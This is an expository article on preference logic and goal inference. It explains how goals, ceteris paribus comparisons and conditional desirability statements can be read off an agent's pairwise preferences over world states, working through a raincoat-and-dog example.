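# Inferring an agent's goals from its pairwise preferences over world states

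## The learning problem: world states, features and comparisons

Inferring an agent's goals from its pairwise preferences means working out what the agent wants from which of two world states it prefers, across a number of such pairs. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program, and it may answer in words or by choosing. The learner is whoever collects the answers. A list of these answers is a poor account of what the agent wants. A better account would name the agent's goals, which are the features of the world that it would rather have than lack when nothing else changes. It would also include conditional desirability statements, for features that the agent wants only in certain circumstances, such as a raincoat in the rain, and trade-off statements, which specify which of two goals the agent gives up when it cannot have both.

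The philosophers Sören Halldén, in 1957, and Georg Henrik von Wright, in 1963, published the earliest full logics of preference. Von Wright's included a principle for comparing two conditions with all else equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains that this principle holds constant every condition that a stated preference does not mention. Decision theorists took a numerical approach. Multiattribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book, breaks an outcome into attributes and identifies conditions under which their separate scores can be combined into one. The two approaches came together in artificial intelligence around 1991. Planning programs of the time treated a goal as a condition that a final state either meets or fails, so they could not choose between two plans that both met it and had no guidance when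 no plan could. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) proposed defining goals by preferences instead. Later work on value learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does or says, starts from observed preferences. It usually produces a single reward or utility function, though Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) proposed a method that infers several objectives and ranks them by priority.

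### World states and features

A world state describes an outcome completely by giving a value to every feature in a fixed vocabulary. A feature is a property that a state has or lacks. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) treats each feature as an elementary sentence that a world state makes either true or false. With *n* features there are at most 2^*n* states, and fewer if the features constrain one another. Constraints also reduce the number of states when features have more than two values. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) imagine a population with three heights and three builds, where everyone short is fat and everyone fat is short, so only five of the nine combinations exist.

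"Complete" means including everything the agent cares about. Wellman and Doyle require the set of outcomes to distinguish every consequence that matters to the agent and that its actions might affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives an example that shows why this matters. Erna, a dinner guest, politely takes nothing when the choice is between the last apple in the basket and nothing, but she takes the apple when there is also an orange. A learner who records only what Erna eats will conclude that her preferences are contradictory. Adding the feature "takes the last piece of fruit" removes the contradiction.

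The learner asks about world states rather than features because questions about features are ambiguous. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat may mean that she would take a dog and no cat over a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, she may mean that she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, she may mean that she would rather not add a cat. World states are mutually exclusive and each specifies every feature, so a question comparing two of them has only one meaning.

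### A running example

Wellman and Doyle illustrate their theory with an agent that has a raincoat and a dog. An adapted version needs three features:

- D: the agent is not out in the rain.
- F: the agent's dog is free of fleas.
- C: the agent wears a raincoat.

The sign ¬ marks an absent feature, so ¬D means the agent is out in the rain. All else equal, the agent prefers D to ¬D and F to ¬F. It prefers to wear the raincoat in the rain and to go without it otherwise. The coat is "right" if the agent is in the rain and wearing it, or out of the rain and not wearing it. D and C determine whether the coat is right, so this is not a fourth feature and there are still eight states.

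Wellman and Doyle give only these directions of preference, which are compatible with many different rankings of the eight states. The table shows three. Each ranking assigns a weight to D, to F and to a right coat, and a state's utility is the sum of the weights of whatever holds in it. The weights for D, F and a right coat are (4, 2, 1) in ranking 1, (2, 4, 1) in ranking 2 and (4, 3, 2) in ranking 3. These weights are illustrative and do not come from Wellman and Doyle.

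| World state | Coat right? | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, F, ¬C | yes | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| D, F, C | no | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| D, ¬F, ¬C | yes | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| D, ¬F, C | no | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| ¬D, F, C | yes | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| ¬D, F, ¬C | no | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| ¬D, ¬F, C | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ¬D, ¬F, ¬C | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eight states make 28 pairs, and the three rankings agree on 24 of them. In the other four, the agent chooses between a state with D and fleas and a state with rain and no fleas. An agent with ranking 1 always stays out of the rain, and an agent with ranking 2 always chooses the flea-free dog. An agent with ranking 3 stays out of the rain in three of the four pairs, but not in the one where it wears the coat in both states. The coat is wrong out of the rain and right in it, so the flea-free dog and the right coat together (3 + 2) outweigh D (4).

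### Comparisons and the order behind them

A comparison is the agent's answer about one pair of world states. The learner assumes that these answers come from a preference order, the agent's whole ranking of world states. The order is based on weak preference, the relation "at least as good as". The agent strictly prefers state *x* to state *y* if *x* is at least as good as *y* but *y* is not at least as good as *x*, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other. Weak preference must be reflexive (every state is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*).

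Wellman and Doyle also assume that the order is complete, so that the agent can rank any two states. Doyle and colleagues drop this assumption in their logic. People sometimes cannot rank two states, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences classifies these gaps by how they might be closed. Some have exactly one resolution, which the agent would find on reflection. Others have several possible resolutions, and nothing yet decides between them. A third kind may never close. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A learner should distinguish these gaps in the agent's preferences from gaps in its own knowledge, which exist only because it has not asked.

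Transitivity is also open to challenge, and one standard counterexample depends on features. An agent compares three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. It prefers the first box to the second for its red ball and sees no difference in the other colours. Similarly, it prefers the second to the third for its green ball and the third to the first for its blue ball, so its preferences form a circle. The best-known argument that a rational agent avoids such circles is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each improvement, can make three trades and end up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that each exchange is always worth some money to her, which a critic can deny. A circle in the learner's data may come from a careless answer, a feature missing from the vocabulary, or an agent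 that has no preference order.

The way the learner obtains comparisons also matters. Economists often infer preferences from choices, an approach that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. In its simplest form, *x* counts as at least as good as *y* if the agent picks *x* when *y* is available. A single choice cannot establish a strict preference, because an indifferent agent also has to pick something. Choices between actions also depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student choosing a degree course, for example, has to guess where it will lead. Asking the agent to compare two fully described world states removes this guesswork. It can also cover states that nobody could choose between, such as winning a lottery and losing it. However, the learner must then often rely on the agent's own report of its preference.

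### Why a ranking is not enough

If the agent answers every question consistently and without error, the learner obtains its whole preference order. With three features, that nearly finishes the job, but the number of states doubles with each new feature: ten features give 1,024 states and 523,776 pairs, and twenty give more than a million states and about 550 billion pairs. Because preferences are transitive, the learner can infer most answers from others, but sorting a million states still takes roughly twenty million comparisons, or nearly two years of eight-hour days at one answer a second. Doyle and Wellman start from this difficulty. They treat the full order as an ideal that nobody can write down directly, because the set of outcomes is astronomically large or infinite and because the criteria that matter change from one problem to the next. They want a language for general patterns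 of preference instead.

General patterns also extend to new cases, which a ranking of any size cannot do. If we add a fourth feature to the example, such as whether the agent's shoes are clean, there are sixteen states, and a ranking of the old eight includes none of them. A learner who knows that the agent wants its dog free of fleas, regardless of anything else, can already predict eight of the new comparisons, one for each combination of the other three features. The prediction may fail, for example if the agent does not mind fleas when its shoes are dirty, but the learner can test it with a few questions.

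Features also help explain an agent's preferences. The eight numbers under ranking 1 fully describe that agent's preferences, but a reader has to study them for a while to see the pattern. Staying out of the rain comes first, fleas come next, and the coat matters only when the first two are equal. This rule reproduces the entire column. Von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, which rest on liking alone, from extrinsic ones, for which the agent has a reason. In his example, a person who prefers claret to hock may simply like the taste, or she may think claret is better for her health. The comparison is the same in both cases. Rules stated in terms of features bring a learner closer to the reason, but only if the vocabulary contains the right features. If it lacks "good for her health", the learner can't discover that reason, however many questions it asks about wine.

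### Order and utility

The numbers in the table form utility functions. A utility function represents a preference order if it gives *x* a higher number than *y* exactly when the agent strictly prefers *x*, and gives them equal numbers exactly when the agent is indifferent. With finitely many states, every complete and transitive order has infinitely many such functions because, as Doyle and Wellman note, any increasing transformation of the numbers represents the same order. For example, squaring the utilities of ranking 1 gives 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0, which leaves all 28 comparisons unchanged.

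Squaring does not preserve the weights. In the original numbers, ridding the dog of fleas always adds 2. After squaring, it adds 24 when the agent is out of the rain without its coat (from 25 to 49) and 8 when the agent is in the rain with its coat on (from 1 to 9). So comparisons cannot show that F is "worth 2" to the agent, but they can show facts about order, such as that an agent with ranking 1 gives up both a flea-free dog and a right coat to stay out of the rain. Abel and Ho (2026) argue more generally, in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. On their account, such numbers get their meaning from the preference relation they refer to, and two utility functions that refer to the same relation mean the same thing.

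Pairwise comparisons of outcomes that are certain don't show how strongly an agent prefers one world state to another. To measure this, a learner usually asks for the agent's preferences between lotteries over outcomes, a method due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Those preferences determine the agent's utilities up to a choice of zero point and unit.

Fitting a utility function is also risky when the agent's order has gaps. Any two numbers can be compared, so the function will rank pairs that the agent does not, and a learner who infers preferences from the numbers will attribute to the agent preferences it doesn't have. Hüyük and colleagues object to single functions for a different reason. They hold that one reward function cannot adequately represent preferences that rest on several competing objectives. In an example as small as this one, that objection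 cannot be about fit, since the weights 4, 2 and 1 reproduce a strict priority of D over F over the coat without error. But a single number doesn't show which objectives there are or how they rank, which is what the learner set out to find.

### Desire and intention

In everyday speech, a goal is something a person both wants and intends to pursue. Wellman and Doyle separate the desire from the commitment. In a planning program, a goal expresses that a state is desirable, and adopting the goal also commits the program to some effort towards that state. Their definition covers only desirability, and they acknowledge that it is therefore a partial account of how planners use goals. Commitment is also useful because a planner committed to certain features no longer has to consider alternatives to them and can search a smaller space.

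Researchers use the word "goal" in different ways. Abel and Ho reserve it for representations that control behaviour, and contrast goals with desires, which may not affect behaviour at all. By their standard, much of what pairwise comparisons reveal would count as desire. Wellman and Doyle's vocabulary suits the learning problem better, because a comparison of world states carries no information about commitment. The dog owner may prefer F to ¬F in every comparison and still never buy flea powder, perhaps because they have more pressing things to do or think the powder does not work. An agent may also desire something outside its power. For example, it may prefer to get out of the rain even when it cannot.

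## Goals as features preferred when all else is equal

"The agent wants its dog free of fleas" is a general claim about the agent's preferences, and its meaning depends on which world states are compared. On the simplest reading, a condition F is a goal if the agent ranks every state with F at least as high as every state without it. Doyle and colleagues considered this reading in 1991 and rejected it because an agent with two such goals would have to be indifferent between all the states that meet exactly one of them.

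### The naive reading and the "no tradeoffs" theorem

Wellman and Doyle use the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The states in which it has bananas differ in many other ways, such as how long it took to get them, how good they are, whether the monkey slips on a peel and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many states with bananas are therefore worse than many states without them. Similarly, a state with a flea-free dog can be worse than one with a flea-ridden dog. Under ranking 1, being in the rain with a flea-free dog and a coat has a utility of 3, while being out of the rain with a flea-ridden dog and no coat has a utility of 5. F therefore fails the naive reading. D passes because the four states with D have utilities from 4 to 7 and the four without it from 0 to 3.

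Suppose D and F were both goals on this reading. Let *x* be any state with D and fleas, and let *y* be any state with rain and no fleas.

1. *x* is at least as good as *y*, because *x* has D and *y* does not.
2. *y* is at least as good as *x*, because *y* has F and *x* does not.
3. The agent is therefore indifferent between *x* and *y*.
4. If *x′* is another state with D and fleas, the agent is also indifferent between *x′* and *y*. By transitivity, it is indifferent between *x* and *x′*. The same argument works for any two states with rain and no fleas.

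So all states that meet exactly one goal rank equally. States that meet both goals are at least as good as these, and states that meet neither are no better than these. Doyle and colleagues call this result "No tradeoffs" and prove it for any number of logically independent goals. The goals can distinguish only total success, partial success and total failure.

The result also affects features unrelated to the two goals. In the example, four states meet exactly one of D and F, some with the agent's coat on and some with it off. An agent caught in the rain with a flea-free dog would have to be indifferent to whether it was wearing its coat. If we required strict preference instead, steps 1 and 2 would contradict each other, and no agent could have both goals.

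Doyle and Wellman later showed that the theorem needs only the weaker assumption that each goal can hold while the other fails. They give the example of someone who prefers high pay to low pay and short hours to long hours. On the naive reading, she must be indifferent between a well-paid job with long hours and a badly paid job with short hours, so she can't later add that she would rather have the money. This is a serious problem for a learner that builds up its account of an agent gradually, because the goals it records first would rule out any trade-off it discovers later.

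Another option is to weaken the word "every". *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008), a paper on the logic of preference, lists eight ways to extend a ranking of states to a ranking of conditions. One requires only that for each state without the feature, some state with it is at least as good. But every feature of the agent's best state passes this test. The best state under ranking 1 is D, F, ¬C, so going without a raincoat would count as a goal, even though the agent wants its coat in the rain. This reading is therefore too weak. Like the naive reading, which is too strong, it compares states that differ in many ways at once.

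### Goals and strict goals

When people state general preferences, they usually have more limited comparisons in mind. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

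Wellman and Doyle make this idea precise with a framing, which describes every state by a list of attribute values and never gives two states the same list. They separate the attribute they want to test from all the others, which form the context. Their definitions, for a feature *g* in a given framing, are:

- *g* is a goal if, for every context *c*, the state (*g*, *c*) is at least as good as the state (¬*g*, *c*), whenever both states are possible.
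- *g* is a strict goal if *g* is a goal and ¬*g* is not. This means that the agent strictly prefers *g* in at least one context.

A goal can be irrelevant in some contexts, but the preference can't reverse in any of them. If the agent doesn't mind fleas when its shoes are dirty, F can still be a strict goal, but if it prefers fleas in that case, F is not a goal. Multiattribute utility theory has a similar condition called preferential independence. Wellman and Doyle note that the usual version is more demanding because it does not let a preference be strict in some contexts and disappear in others.

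*Ceteris paribus* can mean either "all else equal" or "all else normal", and the two are different. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who prefers red wine to white unless she is eating fish. If eating fish is unusual, she prefers red when all else is normal, but not when all else is equal, because her preference reverses when both states include fish. To use the "normal" reading, a learner would need to know which conditions are normal, and it can't learn this from comparisons of states. If our agent is normally indoors, going without a coat would count as a goal on that reading, but not on Wellman and Doyle's definition.

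### A test on comparisons

The definition translates directly into a test. A swap is a comparison between two states that differ in exactly one feature. With *n* binary features and no impossible states, each feature has 2^(*n*−1) swaps, one for each context. The learner asks the agent about all of them and reads off the result:

| Answers to the swaps of *g* | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one for *g*, none against | *g* is a strict goal |
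| At least one against *g*, none for | ¬*g* is a strict goal |
| Indifference every time | *g* and ¬*g* are both goals, but neither is strict |
| Some for *g* and some against | Neither *g* nor ¬*g* is a goal |

With three features, there are four swaps for each. Under ranking 1, the utilities with and without each feature are:

| Feature | With and without the feature, in each context | Result |
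|---|---|---|
| D | 7 and 2, 6 and 3, 5 and 0, 4 and 1 | D is a strict goal |
| F | 7 and 5, 6 and 4, 3 and 1, 2 and 0 | F is a strict goal |
| C | 6 and 7, 4 and 5, 3 and 2, 1 and 0 | Neither C nor ¬C is a goal |

The agent prefers the state without the coat in both swaps out of the rain and the state with the coat in both swaps in the rain. Rankings 2 and 3 give the same results because they depart from ranking 1 only on pairs of states that differ in both D and F, and no such pair is a swap. The test therefore identifies the agent's goals but not which one the agent would give up.

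A single answer against *g* shows that *g* is not a goal, but confirming that *g* is a goal requires asking about every swap. With ten features, there are 512 swaps per feature, or 5,120 in total, which is about one per cent of all possible pairs of states. A learner that asks about only some of the swaps can report that it has found no exception so far.

Achieving a goal doesn't always leave the agent better off because, as Wellman and Doyle point out, it may bring other changes that are bad. Suppose an agent with ranking 1 is indoors without its coat, and its dog has fleas. If the agent puts on the coat and goes out in the rain for flea powder, it achieves F, but its utility falls from 5 to 3.

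### How goals depend on the framing

Wellman and Doyle show that an agent's goals can change when we describe the same states differently, even if its preferences stay the same. In one example, they keep C and F but replace D with two new features, "coat on and out of the rain" and "coat off and out of the rain". The new list still distinguishes all eight states. To test C, we must change it while holding the other three features fixed. Out of the rain this is impossible, because taking off the coat makes one new feature false and the other true. In the rain, both new features are false with or without the coat, so we can change C alone. The agent prefers having the coat on in all of these remaining comparisons, so C is a strict goal.

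We can get the opposite result with "coat on and in the rain" and "coat off and in the rain". Now C can change only out of the rain, where the agent prefers to go without the coat, so ¬C is a strict goal. Wellman and Doyle prove that if some framing makes neither a feature nor its absence a strict goal, then either the agent is indifferent about the feature in every framing, or one framing makes the feature a strict goal and another makes its absence one.

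They also suggest ways to remove the condition. One is to build it into the feature, as in "not in the rain, or wearing a coat". Their framing contains this feature, D, F and "in the rain, or not wearing a coat". With D fixed, "not in the rain, or wearing a coat" can change only in the rain, where it amounts to wearing the coat, so it is a goal. Likewise, "in the rain, or not wearing a coat" can change only out of the rain, where it amounts to not wearing one, so it is also a goal. A simpler option is to replace C with the feature "the coat is right", which we used to calculate the utilities.

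The table shows how ranking 1 fares in six framings.

| Features in the framing | Strict goals under ranking 1 |
|---|---|
| D; F; C | D and F |
| C; F; coat on and out of the rain; coat off and out of the rain | All four |
| C; F; coat on and in the rain; coat off and in the rain | F and the absence of each of the others |
| D; F; not in the rain, or wearing a coat; in the rain, or not wearing a coat | All four |
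| D; F; the coat is right | All three |
| F; C; D and F match (both hold or both fail) | None |

The condition can also disappear if we find a more fundamental feature. Wellman and Doyle suggest that "I am dry" better expresses why the agent wants a raincoat in the rain. If coats never leak, the agent is dry exactly when it is "not in the rain, or wearing a coat", so the two descriptions are equivalent. They stop being equivalent once the vocabulary includes leaky coats and umbrellas. An agent that wants the coat only for protection would prefer being dry in all of these cases. If being dry is held fixed, it might well prefer not to wear the coat, and ¬C would then be an unconditional goal.

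In the framing that treats whether D and F match as a feature, the agent has no goals, not even F. Changing F while keeping this feature fixed also means changing D. When D and F match, the agent compares having both with having neither, and prefers having both. When they do not match, it compares a flea-free dog in the rain with a flea-ridden dog out of the rain, and under ranking 1 it prefers the flea-ridden dog.

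This example contradicts Wellman and Doyle's claim that a goal in an exact framing, one in which every combination of values is possible, is a goal in all framings. F is a goal in the exact framing D, F, C but not in another exact framing of the same eight states. They draw the claim from a theorem that is sound but more limited. It applies when two framings contain the same feature and one compares every pair of states that the other compares. If the feature is a goal in the framing with more comparisons, it is also a goal in the framing with fewer. Wellman and Doyle wrongly assume that an exact framing always includes all the comparisons that other framings make.

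Only a feature that satisfies the naive reading is a goal in every framing that includes it. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some state *y* without *g* to some state *x* with it. We can construct a framing in which *x* and *y* share a context and every other state has its own. The only swap of *g* is then between *x* and *y*, and the agent prefers the state without *g*. Doyle and colleagues use a similar construction in their logic, where they rule out every state except two. Under ranking 1, D is therefore a goal in every framing that includes it, but F is not. By the "no tradeoffs" theorem, an agent can have two independent goals of this kind only if it is indifferent between all the states that meet just one of them. Otherwise, at least one of the two goals depends on the framing.

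### Combining goals and splitting them

Many planning programs divide a goal into parts and pursue the parts separately, or join several goals into one. Doyle and colleagues asked whether these operations always produce real goals, and found that they do not. Their counterexample has two features, *p* and *q*, and an agent that ranks the four states in this order, from best to worst:

1. *p* and *q*
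2. neither
3. *p* only
4. *q* only

The agent wants "*p* and *q*", since having both is better than any of the alternatives. But *p* is not a goal, because the agent prefers to have it if *q* holds and to lack it if *q* fails. The same goes for *q*. For example, *p* could be wearing the left shoe and *q* wearing the right. Someone may want both shoes on but prefer bare feet to a single shoe. If a planner turns "both shoes on" into two separate goals and then finds only the left shoe, it will put that shoe on her and leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

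An agent can also have "A or B" as a goal when neither A nor B is a goal by itself. Suppose someone likes having coffee alone best, then tea alone, then both, and likes having neither least. "Coffee or tea" is a goal, because she prefers every way of getting it to having neither. But coffee is not a goal, because she would rather not have it if she already has tea, and tea is not a goal for the same reason.

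Joining goals is safer, because Doyle and colleagues prove that if two separate features are goals, then having both is a goal, and so is having at least one. The proof uses transitivity. With the coat fixed, D and F together are at least as good as D alone, which is at least as good as neither. The result for "or" also covers complex goals that have no features in common, but the result for "and" does not. For example, someone who wants fruit (an apple or a banana) and clean hands might prefer a banana with dirty hands to an apple with clean hands. "Fruit and clean hands" is then not a goal, because one way of achieving it is worse than one way of failing.

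Doyle and Wellman accept that splitting goals is often useful, but they warn that a planner that does so may act against the preferences it is supposed to serve, or may in effect replace them with different ones. A learner faces the same risk when it knows only that the agent wants both shoes on. Testing the features separately also shows the learner only that the agent's preference for having each shoe on depends on whether the other is on. The learner can find the goal itself only by testing "both shoes on" as a feature.

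### Choosing the features

Wellman and Doyle describe framings as alternative names for the same outcomes. Changing the framing doesn't add or remove any preferences, so a learner that knows the agent's whole ranking can reproduce it in any framing. But the choice of framing affects which patterns the learner reports as goals, so a claim such as "C is a goal" is incomplete without a list of the other features held fixed.

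It also helps to report how many swaps support the claim. C has four swaps in the framing D, F, C, but only two in the framing that makes it a strict goal, because the other two would need states that don't exist. If the other features completely determine the one under test, it has no swaps and passes as a goal without any evidence. Wellman and Doyle call such a framing redundant. A learner can avoid missing swaps by using an exact framing, but the features may still not be sensible, as "D and F match" shows.

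When an agent prefers a feature in some comparisons but not others, the pattern of exceptions can suggest a better vocabulary. Suppose the agent prefers having a raincoat when it rains and not having one otherwise. The learner can record a desirability statement conditional on rain, or look for a deeper feature such as being dry. Both may fit the existing comparisons but lead to different predictions about new cases. If the agent wants to be dry, it should welcome an umbrella in the rain, whereas a rule about raincoats makes no prediction about umbrellas. A few questions about umbrellas would therefore help the learner decide whether being dry belongs in its vocabulary.

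### "All else equal" without fixed coordinates

A framing describes each state as a list of values, like coordinates, and a swap changes one value while keeping the others fixed. In 1991 Doyle, Wellman and their co-authors also looked for definitions of "all else equal" that did not require a new framing for every condition they wanted to test.

Doyle and colleagues allow a goal to be any sentence built from a fixed set of elementary features. The support of a sentence is the smallest set of elementary features that settles whether it is true, and "all else" is every feature outside the support. To test a sentence, we compare every way of making it true with every way of making it false, keeping all else fixed. For a single feature such as F, this is the ordinary swap test. For "not in the rain, or wearing a coat", the support is D and C, so only F stays fixed. Under ranking 1, with a flea-free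 dog, the three states where the sentence is true have utilities of 7, 6 and 3, and the one where it is false has a utility of 2. With fleas, the utilities are 5, 4 and 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. The sentence is a goal because the true states rank higher in both cases. It was also a goal in Wellman and Doyle's framing.

"The coat is right" gives a different result. Its support is also D and C, so the test compares being in the rain with a coat (3, with a flea-free dog) to being out of the rain with an unnecessary coat (6). The coat is right in the worse state, so the sentence is not a goal. It was a goal in the framing D, F, "the coat is right" because D stayed fixed. With support, the learner doesn't have to choose a framing for each sentence, but everything the sentence mentions can vary at once.

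Doyle and colleagues mention an alternative, which they were developing elsewhere, based on minimal change. We start from a state and make the sentence true or false by changing as little as possible, or nothing if it already has the value we want. They borrow this idea from theories of counterfactuals, which judge what would have happened by the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Minimal change alone does not make "the coat is right" count as a goal. An agent out of the rain with its coat on can make the coat right by taking it off or by going out into the rain. Each option changes one feature, and the second makes the agent worse off. We would also need to say that taking off a coat is a smaller change than going out into the rain. A measure of similarity can rank the changes this way, but someone has to choose the measure.

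Hansson's proposal in *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) also allows for similarity. He replaces complete possible worlds with alternatives that specify everything that matters in the context and leave other details open. A separate function selects which pairs of alternatives are relevant to a comparison, and he suggests that it could select them by how similar they are. For the tables, it would pick out a round one and a square one of about the same price and leave out pairs that differ greatly.

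Doyle and Wellman went further in 1994 and defined "all else equal" without deriving it from features. Their "contextual equivalence" specifies, for each set of conditions under comparison, which states count as otherwise the same. To make "the coat is right" a goal, we can specify that two states are otherwise the same if they agree on D and F. This approach can reproduce the results of a framing without its coordinates, but it guarantees very little unless we restrict which states can count as the same. Doyle and Wellman describe restrictions that restore useful rules, including the rule that two separate goals can be joined into one.

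Von Wright's earlier principle holds constant whatever a stated preference does not mention, so it depends on how the preference is worded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic notes that this principle conflicts with substitution, the usual logical rule that a letter can stand for any sentence. When a letter is replaced with a sentence that mentions a further condition, the principle no longer holds that condition constant.

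Van Benthem and colleagues avoid this dependence on wording by listing what is held fixed. Two states are comparable if they agree on every item in the list. An empty list gives the naive reading, and a list of all the other features gives Wellman and Doyle's test. Lists in between can also be informative. Under ranking 1, D is a goal even with an empty list, because every state with D beats every state without it. F becomes a goal once D is held fixed, and "the coat is right" becomes one once both D and F are held fixed. In this ranking, the shortest list that makes a feature a goal contains exactly the features that can outweigh it.

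## Statements that a feature is desirable under a condition

In the framing D, F, C, a raincoat is not a goal, because the agent wants it only in the rain. A learner can record this as two conditional statements: having a raincoat is desirable given rain, and having no raincoat is desirable given that the agent is out of the rain. But researchers have given "*p* is desirable given *q*" several meanings, and an agent's preferences can satisfy a statement under one meaning and violate it under another.

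### Three tests on the preference order

Let *p* be the presence or absence of a feature, and let *q* be a condition that does not involve that feature. Three of the readings compare only states where *q* holds:

- On the all-else-equal reading, the agent prefers *p* to ¬*p* in every context where *q* holds.
- On the best-state reading, all of the agent's most preferred *q*-states have *p*.
- On the strong reading, the agent prefers every state with *p* and *q* to every state with *q* but not *p*.

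The all-else-equal reading applies the swap test for goals only to *q*-states and requires strict preference. It follows the tradition of von Wright, Doyle and Wellman, and Hansson. In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) proposed the best-state reading, which he writes as I(*p*|*q*), or "ideally *p* given *q*". He also defined an unconditional version of the strong reading for wishes such as having a certain customer's deliveries arrive on time no matter what else happens.

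Ranking 1 gives these results:

| Statement | All else equal | Best state | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coat is desirable given rain | Yes (3 over 2, 1 over 0) | Yes (the best state in the rain has a coat) | No (1 is below 2) |
| No coat is desirable | No (it fails in the rain) | Yes (the best state has no coat) | No |
| No coat is desirable out of the rain | Yes (7 over 6, 5 over 4) | Yes | No (5 is below 6) |
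| A flea-free dog is desirable given rain | Yes | Yes | Yes (3 and 2 over 1 and 0) |

"A coat is desirable given rain" is false under the strong reading because the agent would rather be in the rain with no coat and a flea-free dog than with a coat and a flea-ridden dog.

If every combination of features is possible, a statement that is true under the strong reading is also true under the other two. The strong reading compares all the pairs that the all-else-equal reading compares, and more. A statement that is true under the all-else-equal reading is also true under the best-state reading, because adding *p* to a *q*-state that lacks it would improve that state, so a *q*-state without *p* cannot be the best. The reverse does not hold, as "no coat is desirable" shows.

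Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010), in *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, use the same form of statement to express both the all-else-equal and strong readings. They adopt van Benthem and colleagues' list of what is held fixed and add the condition *q* to both sides of the comparison. Listing all the other features gives the all-else-equal reading, and leaving the list empty gives the strong reading. They place Boutilier's logic in a separate family, where other things are normal rather than equal.

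The readings also differ in how many comparisons they require. With ten features, there are 512 states in the rain. Confirming that a coat is desirable in all of them takes 256 comparisons on the all-else-equal reading. Finding the best of the 512 states takes 511, if there are no ties. The strong reading also takes 511, because the learner has to find the worst state with a coat and the best state without one, then compare them.

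If a flea-free dog is desirable in the rain under the strong reading, the learner can infer that avoiding fleas takes priority while the agent is in the rain, because nothing else in the vocabulary can make up for them. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) defines "strong desire" in the same way, but without a condition. Its example is two vehicles that meet at a crossroads, each with a strong desire to avoid a collision and a strong desire not to lose time. The "no tradeoffs" theorem doesn't rule this out, because the two desires are not independent. A collision always delays both vehicles.

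### General desires with exceptions

People often state a general wish and mention the exceptions later. In Boutilier's example, someone prefers coffee, but if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, he prefers tea. If it is also late at night, he prefers coffee despite the wait. Each later statement overrides the one before it in a more specific situation. Boutilier calls such preferences defeasible, and his logic for them matches existing logics of default reasoning, which handle generalisations such as "birds fly" alongside exceptions such as "penguins don't".

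On the best-state reading, all three statements can be true together. The best state overall has coffee and no delay, the best state with a delay has tea, and the best state with a delay late at night has coffee. On the all-else-equal reading, the first two statements contradict each other. The first requires coffee to be preferred to tea in every context, including those with a delay, and the second requires tea to be preferred to coffee when there is a delay. Similarly, Ranking 1 satisfies both "no coat is desirable" and "a coat is desirable given rain" on the best-state reading, but no preference order can satisfy both on the all-else-equal reading.

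A learner using the all-else-equal reading must therefore build each exception into the general rule. It would record that having no coat is desirable when it isn't raining, and would have to rewrite that rule if it later found that the agent also wants a coat in snow. With the best-state reading, it could keep "having no coat is desirable" and add a statement about snow. But the general statement then supports very few predictions. On its own, it tells the learner only that the agent's best states have no coat, which isn't enough to predict the agent's preference in any particular swap. Boutilier derives more predictions from such statements by assuming that the user has no preferences other than the stated ones. This assumption saves the user work, but it may be false.

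Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Distribution of Goals Addressed to a Group of Agents*, apply the best-state reading to an agent that has to finish a door. The agent prefers the door lacquered, but if the door is not sanded, it prefers it unlacquered. If no states are tied, three rankings of the four states satisfy both statements. All three put the sanded and lacquered door first and rank an unsanded door higher if it is unlacquered. They differ only in whether the sanded but unlacquered door comes second, third or fourth.

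Neither statement expresses a preference for sanding, but sanding is desirable in all three rankings. This follows from a theorem of Boutilier's logic that if a desire has an exception, the exceptional condition is undesirable. Suppose that one of the agent's best states had an unsanded door. That state would also be one of the best states with an unsanded door, so its door would be unlacquered. But the door is lacquered in all of the best states. Similarly, if the agent generally wants no coat but wants one when it rains, it would ideally be out of the rain.

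This limits the kinds of exception the reading can express. Suppose someone wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, and likes the best morning and the best evening equally. Some of her best states have tea, so coffee is not unconditionally desirable, even if she drinks it nine times out of ten. Boutilier uses a separate ranking for how normal or likely states are, which a learner can't recover from comparisons of how good they are.

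The best-state reading is most useful for deciding what to aim for when the agent can't change the condition. Boutilier reads I(*p*|*q*) roughly as "if *q*, do *p*", but warns that it may be better to change *q*. For example, an agent that finds the door unsanded should leave it bare if it has no sandpaper, and should otherwise sand and lacquer it. Similarly, "a coat is desirable given rain" and the fact that it is raining do not together imply that a coat is desirable unconditionally, since the agent might do better to go indoors and take the coat off. But if going without a coat is desirable out of the rain, and being out of the rain is desirable, then going without a coat is desirable unconditionally.

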